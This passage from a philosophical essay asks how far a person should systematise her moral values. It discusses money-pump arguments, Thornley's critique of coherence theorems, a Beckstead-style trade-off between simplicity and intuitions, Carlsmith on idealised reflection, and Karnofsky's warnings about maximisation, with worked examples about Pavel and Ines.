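Ngo's trolley example shows that the standard isn't trivial. A person who approves of pulling the lever, condemns pushing the man, and says it makes no moral difference whether she uses a lever or her hands has to change something. She might decide that the difference is that pushing uses the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track is merely in the way. She might instead condemn both acts, accept both, or admit that using her hands does matter to her. Most of these changes leave her with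 as many values as before, and the first may add one.

Ngo told Ruthenis that resolving such clashes by moral philosophy is basically equivalent to systematising. If every such resolution counts as systematising, then anyone who thinks carefully about her values systematises them, but this sense of the word is much weaker than the one Ngo uses elsewhere. For example, someone who adds a distinction about using people's bodies has made her views clearer without finding a simpler value behind them.

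A systematiser might object that a person with enough values can always find a "relevant difference" between two cases. Pavel could say that his colleague's father is less attached to his flat, or that he was an unusually ungrateful child and has more to repay. This is a weakness, but Pavel can limit it by asking whether he would accept the same difference when it counted against him. If attachment to a flat justifies spending more on his father, it should also justify spending less on a father who has just moved and dislikes the neighbours.

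### What a money pump proves

Economists and philosophers have a separate argument for putting one's preferences in order, which doesn't depend on whether moral answers are arbitrary. A person with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, can lose money and get nothing in return.

Suppose Ines prefers the hospice to her brother, the nets to the hospice, and her brother to the nets, and will pay two euros to act on any of these preferences. She has set aside 300 euros for her brother. She pays two euros to redirect the money to the hospice, two more to redirect it to the nets, and another two to send it back to her brother. Her brother is again due to get 300 euros, but she is six euros poorer. After fifty rounds, she will have spent 300 euros on fees, as much as she meant to give away.

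She could avoid this by looking ahead. If she knows that the three offers are coming, she knows she would take the last one, so switching from the hospice to the nets means paying two more fees to end up with her brother. Since she prefers the hospice, she will take the first offer and stop there.

Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore sets a stricter standard. The person must end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what decisions she would face. Ines can fail this test too. Suppose the 300 euros will go to her brother unless she redirects them, and she knows that she has the following choices:

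1. On Monday, she can pay two euros to make the gift to her brother final.
2. If she doesn't, she can redirect the money to the nets on Tuesday, free of charge, and that will be final.
3. If she does neither, she can redirect it to the hospice on Wednesday, also free. Otherwise her brother gets it.

On Wednesday she would choose the hospice, because she prefers it to her brother. On Tuesday, then, turning down the nets would mean giving to the hospice, so she would choose the nets. On Monday, not paying would therefore mean giving to the nets. She prefers her brother to the nets, even at a cost of two euros, so she pays. But if she had not paid and had then turned down both later offers, her brother would have received the money anyway.

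This shows that if her preferences form a circle, and she acts on them at each step and expects to go on doing so, some possible series of choices would leave her worse off by her own standards than she could have been. Her preferences have this problem even though nobody is likely to make her these offers. The argument doesn't establish which of the three preferences she should give up, however. She could also resolve on Monday to turn down both offers and then keep to her plan, though on Wednesday she would have to pass over the option she liked better. Philosophers disagree about whether doing that would be rational.

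### Thornley's objection

People sometimes conclude that a rational person must be able to rank everything. The claim is common in discussions of AI, where writers say that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as though it were maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better by the agent's own preferences, and expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists.

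His discussion of the best-known candidate, a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows why. The theorem says that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. As *There are no coherence theorems* explains, one of these is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent likes one at least as much as the other. So if Ines has no view about her brother and the hospice, the theorem implies that we can't represent her this way, but not that she will lose anything.

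One might try to show the loss with another money pump. Suppose Ines can't rank 300 euros for the hospice against either 305 or 300 for her brother. She starts with 305 for her brother and accepts a swap to 300 for the hospice, since she doesn't prefer what she is giving up. She then accepts a swap to 300 for her brother for the same reason. Her brother has lost five euros, and she has gained nothing she values.

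Thornley answers that Ines can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down 305 euros for her brother when she switched to the hospice, so she now refuses to switch to 300 for him and keeps the hospice. The policy never makes her act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer 300 for her brother to what she has.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a concrete case of a highly intelligent, economically useful system with incomplete preferences that didn't seem foolish. Another reply is that anyone watching Ines would think she had a complete ranking. She gave up a gift of 305 euros to her brother in favour of the hospice, then refused to switch back for a smaller one, so she behaves as if she ranked the hospice at least as high as the larger gift.

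That may be true of her behaviour after the swap, but it doesn't show that she had ranked the options all along. If she had started with 305 euros for the hospice, the same policy could have led her to switch to her brother and stay there, and an observer would have inferred a different ranking. The apparent ranking depends on the order of the offers, which she doesn't care about. So a person can avoid this kind of loss while leaving some of her conflicts unsettled, as Nagel and Berlin thought she might have to. A money pump gives her a reason to remove circular preferences, but not to rank every pair of options.

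### Consistency with any number of values

Even if Thornley were wrong and a rational person had to rank everything, her values wouldn't have to be few or simple. If Ines ranks her options by adding up weighted scores, her preferences won't be circular, whether she has three separate concerns or fifteen.

Rawls says something similar about people who balance principles by intuition. We can draw curves through the combinations of welfare and equality that such a person finds equally just, and use the curves to predict her judgements. Her judgements have a "consistent and definite structure", although she knows of no ethical principle behind the curves, and perhaps there is none. Most people who compromised in the war dilemma also answered consistently while giving weight to two values.

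A ranking can also be consistent without making much sense. Someone who always gave to whichever charity came first in the alphabet could not lose money through a cycle of trades. Friends who thought this was a bad way to choose would have to explain what was wrong with caring about the alphabet, and a money pump argument wouldn't help them do that.

A single simple value doesn't guarantee consistency. Imagine a utilitarian who cares only about welfare but treats any two options as equal if she can't notice the difference between them. She is about to pay for 1,000 mosquito nets when a supplier asks whether she would mind 999. She doesn't, and later she doesn't mind 998 either. After a hundred such requests she has agreed to 900, even though all she ever wanted was to maximise welfare.

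## Whether there is a correct degree of systematisation

A person can be consistent whether she has one value or fifteen, so she can't work out how far to unify her values just by aiming for consistency. In his exchange with Kulveit, Ngo wrote that it is desirable neither to systematise one's values fully nor to conserve them fully. He added that finding out whether there is a "correct" amount of systematisation would probably take "a theory of cognition and morality that we don't yet have".

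Kulveit was more hopeful about cognition. He thinks the brain constantly solves a similar problem when it reconciles its concrete and abstract predictions, and he suggested that the same mathematics might apply to moral theories. If he is right, we might learn why some people systematise more than others, but we would still have to ask whether those people do it too much.

### The price of a principle

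Ngo's trade-off between simplicity and conservatism resembles a problem in statistics. A scientist who has plotted ten measurements can always draw a curve through all of them if she lets it wiggle enough. Such a curve usually makes bad predictions, because it follows the errors in her measurements as well as the real pattern. Statisticians call this overfitting. If she insists on a straight line whatever the measurements are, she may underfit and miss the pattern. Beckstead (2013), in a thesis on the importance of shaping the far future, argues that moral philosophers have literally the same problem when they fit moral theories to intuitions.

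We can make the trade-off exact by giving each theory a cost and choosing the cheapest:

cost = intuitions contradicted + λ × number of principles

Here λ (lambda) sets how many intuitions an extra principle must save to be worth having. If λ is 2, it must save more than two.

Suppose Pavel finds it obvious that he may pay for his father's nurse, that he shouldn't break a promise for a tiny gain in welfare, and that a surgeon must not kill a healthy person for organs even if nobody would find out. Utilitarianism has one principle and contradicts all three intuitions, so it scores 3 + λ. Pavel could instead adopt four principles: promote welfare, look after your parents, keep your promises, and don't kill innocent people. These contradict none of his intuitions and score 4λ. Utilitarianism does better only if 3 + λ is less than 4λ, so λ must be above 1.

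He has other options, though. Looking after his father and keeping promises might both be ways of honouring commitments to particular people. If so, three principles cover the same cases as four, and anyone who gives simplicity any weight should prefer the three. He could also drop the principle about killing and accept what follows for the surgeon.

| Pavel's principles | Intuitions contradicted | Cost if λ = 0.5 | Cost if λ = 1.5 | Cost if λ = 3 |
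|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare only | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Welfare and commitments | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Welfare, commitments, no killing | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| The original four | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The three principles have the lowest total when λ is below 1, the two principles when it is between 1 and 2, and utilitarianism only when it is above 2. Someone who compares utilitarianism only with an untidy list of duties will therefore underestimate how high λ must be for utilitarianism to be the best option.

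The counting is crude. Pavel could get a lower count by calling "follow my list" a single principle. A theory with several principles also needs weights to resolve conflicts between them, and Beckstead would count each weight as a further complication. Some intuitions are much firmer than others and should count for more. Still, the formula helps show where people disagree, because two people can accept the same intuitions and the same list of theories and differ only over λ.

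Statisticians often choose λ by fitting curves to part of the data using several values of λ, then keeping the value that best predicts the rest. Pavel could do something similar by writing down principles that fit half of his intuitions and checking them against the other half. But he would learn only which λ best predicts his own intuitions. If they are all biased in the same direction, the half he set aside will share the bias. Whether that matters depends on what, if anything, his intuitions are evidence of.

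### If there are moral facts

Moral realists think some moral claims are true in a full sense, as claims about the weather can be. A realist can therefore try to choose the λ most likely to lead her to the true theory.

Beckstead approaches this with Bayes' rule. A theory's probability after we have seen the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the theory were true. He doesn't put numbers on moral theories, but his approach gives a formula for λ under some simple assumptions. Suppose each intuition has the same chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, and each extra principle multiplies a theory's prior probability by r. Then the most probable theory is the one with the lowest cost when

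λ = log(1/r) / log((1 − e)/e)

If each extra principle makes a theory a quarter as likely beforehand, Pavel should choose as follows.

| Chance that an intuition is wrong | λ | Best theory for Pavel |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | Welfare, commitments, no killing |
| 25% | 1.26 | Welfare and commitments |
| 40% | 3.42 | Welfare only |

So a realist needs to know how often moral intuitions are wrong, and how strongly she should expect the moral truth to be simple.

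Beckstead thinks our intuitions are wrong quite often. People in the past confidently accepted slavery and the subjection of women, and he sees no reason to think we are the first generation to be mostly free of such mistakes. Psychologists have also found moral judgements that are hard to defend. In one study, people would pay about as much to spare 9,000 people a kidney stone as to spare 90,000. In another, participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. Philosophers' verdicts on moral dilemmas, like other people's, depend on the order in which they read the dilemmas.

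Beckstead also treats errors in our intuitions as correlated. He imagines a compass that someone has set to point in one roughly correct direction, with a little random variation. A hundred readings are hardly better than one. Likewise, twenty variations on the surgeon story are not twenty separate pieces of evidence against utilitarianism. If all three of Pavel's intuitions came from one bias, such as caring more about people he can picture, contradicting all three would be little worse than contradicting one. Utilitarianism's total penalty would then be about 1 + λ, the lowest of the theories whenever λ was above 0.5.

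Beckstead doesn't excuse every contradiction in this way. Average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average welfare, implies that a world of people in agony would improve if we added many more people in slightly milder agony. He thinks this is a very strong objection because the theory's supporters never intended the result, had been thinking about different cases, and are sure, like everyone else, that adding miserable lives is bad. But people may be less sure of this than he supposes. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* (Caviola and Greene, 2024) reports research in which people sometimes preferred to add suffering individuals to a miserable world if this raised the average, though they focused less on averages when they thought more carefully.

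Caviola and Greene also describe an experiment on the footbridge dilemma. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off the bridge by hand, 31 per cent of people approved. When a switch would drop him through a trapdoor instead, 59 per cent approved. Almost nobody thinks it should matter whether you use your hands, so some of the resistance to pushing him looks like a mistake. But 41 per cent didn't approve of using the trapdoor either, and this experiment gives no reason to discount their view. Caviola and Greene say psychology can't prove utilitarianism correct, though it can weaken some of the intuitive arguments against it.

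There are two reasons to be careful about the case for widespread error. First, we know that defenders of slavery were wrong only because we trust some of our own moral judgements, so the historical record can't show that moral judgement is worthless. Second, Beckstead says that intuitions about general principles are as suspect as intuitions about cases. "Everyone's welfare counts equally" is one such intuition about principles. If Pavel raises e because people make so many moral mistakes, he should also be less confident in the judgement that attracted him to utilitarianism.

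A simple theory doesn't reliably prevent terrible conclusions either. Beckstead's list of great philosophers with outrageous opinions includes Kant, who derived his ethics from one principle and offered contorted justifications for his views on women and on children born outside marriage. Mill, a utilitarian, was well ahead of his time on slavery, women and animals. Two philosophers are far too few to show which theories protect people from the prejudices of their time.

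The evidence that moral truth is simple is weaker than the evidence that intuitions are unreliable. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao adapts an argument from the philosophy of science. If two students hand in identical essays, we suspect they worked together, because writing the same words independently would be an extraordinary coincidence. Similarly, suppose injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are all wrong. This pattern is much less surprising if they are wrong for one shared reason, such as causing suffering, than if each is wrong independently of the others.

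Seven possible duties, each either real or not, give 2⁷ = 128 combinations. If all combinations were equally likely, the actual one would have a probability of 1 in 128. If one of ten features explained everything, the actual pattern would have a probability of 1 in 10. Every extra independent duty halves the probability of the pattern, so the argument roughly amounts to setting r at one half, which is a fairly mild preference for simplicity. Even if a quarter of Pavel's intuitions were wrong, λ would be only about 0.63, and he should keep three principles. He should be a utilitarian only if more than about 41 per cent of his intuitions were wrong.

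Even this may overstate the case for simplicity. Ross would have thought, before considering the matter, that injuring people was more likely to be wrong than permissible. A pluralist who already expects the familiar duties to be real would not see the pattern as a coincidence that needs explaining.

Realists also disagree about how simple they should expect morality to be. Zhao observes that those who think moral facts are part of the natural world tend to favour simple theories, because they think nature usually has simple explanations. Those who think morality is a separate domain don't have this reason. If they regard simple and complicated theories as equally likely, r is 1 and λ is zero, however unreliable their intuitions are. Evidence of moral error is therefore a reason to prefer a simple theory only if one already has some reason to expect simplicity. Beckstead accepts this. He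 notes that some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, doubt that simplicity is a virtue in ethics, and he addresses his conclusion to people who already think it is.

### If careful reflection decides

Someone can doubt that there are moral facts independent of us and still think that Pavel might be wrong about what he should value. On one popular view, what is valuable for him depends on what he would value under better conditions, for instance if he knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through. The right λ would then be the one he would settle on under those conditions.

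Rawls gave the best-known account of such reflection. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with general principles, revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Pavel might begin with the principle that he should maximise welfare and notice that it implies paying the nurse is wrong. He might then add an exception for people who depend on him, realise that it would also permit the colleague to spend a fortune on her horse, and revise the exception.

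In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that this procedure already needs a weight for simplicity, because Pavel has to decide at each step whether to complicate the principle or give up the judgement. A realist can look for the weight that most often leads to true answers, but Pavel can't do this if an answer is right simply because the procedure produced it. Carlsmith considers borrowing the weight that works in physics or statistics, but simplicity is useful there only because the truth is often simple. It is unclear why the same weight should apply where there is no independent truth.

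Pavel's present attitudes may not settle how much weight simplicity should get, because he may be as divided about that as he is about the nurse. He could also be mistaken about it. If he finds that his preferred weight would require him to give up his devotion to his father, he might reasonably question the weight and keep the devotion.

He also can't just ask what weight he would choose after ideal reflection, because he first needs to know which reflection is ideal. Approving of the process afterwards wouldn't show that it was ideal. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, who are then glad they read it. A philosophy seminar might likewise turn its students into utilitarians who are then glad they took it.

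People might also reach different conclusions on reflection depending on where they start. Suppose Pavel reads Peter Singer at nineteen and spends the next thirty years among people who give away much of their income. When his father becomes ill, he may see his attachment to him as a bias to correct. If he instead looks after his father first and reads Singer afterwards, he may take the attachment as proof that Singer left something out. More information need not settle the disagreement between these two versions of Pavel, because they could agree on every fact about nurses and malaria.

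Carlsmith thinks a person's possible reflective selves might still agree about a lot. Few of them would devote their lives to eating as many bricks as possible, for example. Suppose every plausible version of Pavel settled on a λ between 0.7 and 1.8. They would all merge his duties to his father with his duties to people he has made promises to, and they would all reject utilitarianism, but they would disagree about whether to keep a separate principle against killing. There would then be a range of acceptable degrees of systematisation, and no single correct one.

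One commenter on the essay proposed that people should idealise themselves in small steps, approving each one before taking the next. This seems safer than trusting a remote, perfectly informed version of oneself. However, the same commenter noted that a person isn't a single coherent entity, and that different ways of idealising her could lead to different balances between her conflicting desires. If Pavel's first step is to spend a month reading about malaria, his concern for strangers will have more influence on his second.

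Carlsmith concludes that a person can take advice from imagined versions of herself who have reflected more, but has to choose which of them to trust. If Carlsmith is right, Pavel can't expect to learn exactly how systematic to be by predicting what he would think after more reflection, and has to decide part of it himself.

### If simplicity is only a preference

In a later essay, *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, Carlsmith asks why anyone who doesn't believe in moral truth should fit curves to their intuitions at all. They could instead do whatever seems reasonable in each case, which would in effect set their λ to zero.

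He considers three objections to that policy: a slaveholder could have followed it and never noticed anything wrong, it gives no compact description of what a person values, and it provides no general principle to fall back on when her intuitions don't cover a new case. None of these is decisive by itself. Someone who denies that there are moral facts still has to explain in what sense the slaveholder's policy was mistaken. A short description of her values may be convenient, but ethics isn't about predicting oneself. And she can deal with most new cases when they arise.

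The most obvious alternative is that some people just prefer their values to be simple and orderly. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares, who says he is built to care more about people close to him and also to care about impartiality, and that he cares about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself. Ngo takes a similar view in *Value systematization*, where he calls simplicity and conservatism "meta-values", or values about what one's values should be like. On this view, Soares has a higher λ than someone who is untroubled by such tensions, and neither is making a mistake.

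Carlsmith's first worry about this answer is that ethicists don't treat consistency as one preference among many. They don't accept a contradiction just because avoiding it would be slightly inconvenient. This objection is weaker against a preference for simplicity, because a person can insist that her principles never contradict each other and still weigh the number of principles against other things she cares about. Zhao thinks that without moral facts there may be no justification for giving up intuitions in exchange for a simpler theory. That might trouble a philosopher who expects everyone to accept the exchange, but people don't usually need a justification for their preferences.

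Some utilitarians don't have the preference, however. Carlsmith describes moral realist friends who accept the "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy people. This follows from the view that we should maximise total welfare. His friends tell him that if they stopped believing in moral truth, they would obviously choose the smaller population, and they expect they would care much less about consistency. So their utilitarianism depends on a belief about what morality requires.

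This partly fits Kulveit's picture, since their stated principle overrides other things they want. But they don't seem confused about it. They are more like someone who takes a job out of duty and admits she would prefer another. If they stopped believing in moral truth, they might care less about total welfare, whereas someone with Ngo's systematised values should go on caring about it.

If λ is a preference, Pavel can still be wrong about his own. He may sincerely say that he wants one simple principle and then keep every exception he is attached to. In a sequel to the essay, Carlsmith says that a bare preference for order may help explain why ethics is worth doing, but doesn't fully capture why it matters to him. Many people who revise their values would probably agree. A woman who stops eating meat because she can find no relevant difference between pigs and dogs may have realised that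 something she already cared about was at stake, and may have no interest in a tidy set of principles.

### Different degrees for different decisions

Pavel doesn't need the same λ in every domain. Ngo notes that people feel little urge to systematise their taste in food, and it is hard to see what they lose by this. Someone who likes both olives and custard has no conflict to settle and harms nobody by having no theory of taste.

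The formula for λ gives a realist a more general reason for variation, because intuitions may be more reliable about some subjects than others. Our feelings respond very badly to large numbers, so when Pavel compares two charities that help strangers, he should give much more weight to a simple principle, such as saving as many lives as possible, than to which appeal moves him more. He knows far more about what his father needs, because he has decades of experience and soon finds out when he has got something wrong. Julia Wise's separate budget for doing as much good as possible fits this division well.

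How far a person should systematise her values also depends on her role. A health official deciding between two treatments for thousands of patients needs more explicit principles than she does for choosing a birthday present, for the reason Williams gave about public officials. But she might also reasonably refuse to let a simple theory override a widely accepted rule against deceiving patients, because any mistake would affect so many people.

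Beckstead uses a mixed approach to a problem in his own field. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, maximising expected value can require us to give up a near-certain great good for a tiny chance of something vastly better. If there is a limit, it can require us to refuse very small risks even when the possible gain is enormous. He suggests relying on each theory where its results seem plausible. He considers this the best option available given how poorly we understand such cases, though he doesn't claim it is ultimately correct. This is a notable concession from someone who thinks philosophers trust their intuitions too much, because his intuitions help him decide where each theory applies.

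Varying λ by domain is difficult because many decisions don't belong clearly to one domain. The 1,500 euros for the nurse is a matter of family loyalty and also a large sum that could save children's lives. If Pavel files it under "family", he will keep paying, and if he files it under "giving", he probably won't. The method doesn't tell him which label to use, and he can easily choose the one that gives the answer he wants. The method is most useful when different labels lead to the same answer. For example, if his father would be just as content in the public care home, Pavel could reach the same decision under either label.

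### The dangers of too much and too little

Holden Karnofsky, who spent years directing large charitable grants, warned effective altruists against too much systematisation. His post *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022) argued that maximising anything is dangerous unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing to maximise. He thought effective altruists were trying to maximise something they can't define or measure and strongly disagree about. He believed they mostly avoided the dangers, but he credited their good judgement and moderation rather than the ideas of effective altruism. The post appeared that September, two months before Sam Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed. Karnofsky later wrote that he would now be less reassuring about how well the movement avoids the dangers.

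An example shows why a missing value can matter so much. Suppose Pavel divides 100 units of effort between helping strangers and looking after people close to him, and each activity produces value equal to the square root of the effort he puts into it. The table shows what share of the best possible result he would achieve.

| Effort for strangers and for people close to him | If both matter equally | If only strangers matter |
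|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 71% | 100% |
| 80 and 20 | 95% | 89% |
| 50 and 50 | 100% | 71% |

If Pavel doesn't know whether both matter, the middle row is attractive because he never does very badly. A utilitarian could reasonably object to the square roots, which make each further unit of effort add less than the one before. One donor's money makes so little difference to malaria that the last euro may do as much good as the first. The example also leaves out the danger for which Karnofsky's warning may matter most, that a determined maximiser might lie or steal for the sake of the goal. If he has chosen the wrong goal or miscalculated, he has harmed people, and he can't undo that by redirecting his effort next year.

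Caviola and Greene, like Hare, advise utilitarians to rely on rules and virtues in practice, and they call constraints against causing harm essential guardrails. A utilitarian who follows this advice could behave much like someone with several principles.

Trusting one's intuitions also has dangers, because a person who keeps every value she was brought up with will keep any that are prejudices. In *Future proof ethics*, Karnofsky himself looks for ways to make decisions that, after a great deal of moral progress, will seem better than those our "peer-trained intuitions" recommend.

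Beckstead is especially suspicious of intuitions that serve people with power at the expense of people who can't defend themselves. He has in mind the neglect of future generations, but Pavel's intuition about the nurse also fits this description. It benefits his own family, while the children who might have had the nets have no say. Pavel therefore has reason to examine it more critically than an intuition that goes against his interests, though it may still be right, since parents and children probably do have special duties to each other.

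Pavel wouldn't necessarily need fewer principles to correct it. A person can extend her concern to many more people, as in one of Ngo's milder cases of systematisation, while keeping several separate duties. Someone who thinks promises, gratitude and relief from suffering all matter can come to see that they matter among foreigners too. He could keep all three principles and still move some of the nurse's money to the nets, because his duty to promote welfare would weigh more if he paid proper attention to how many children it concerned.
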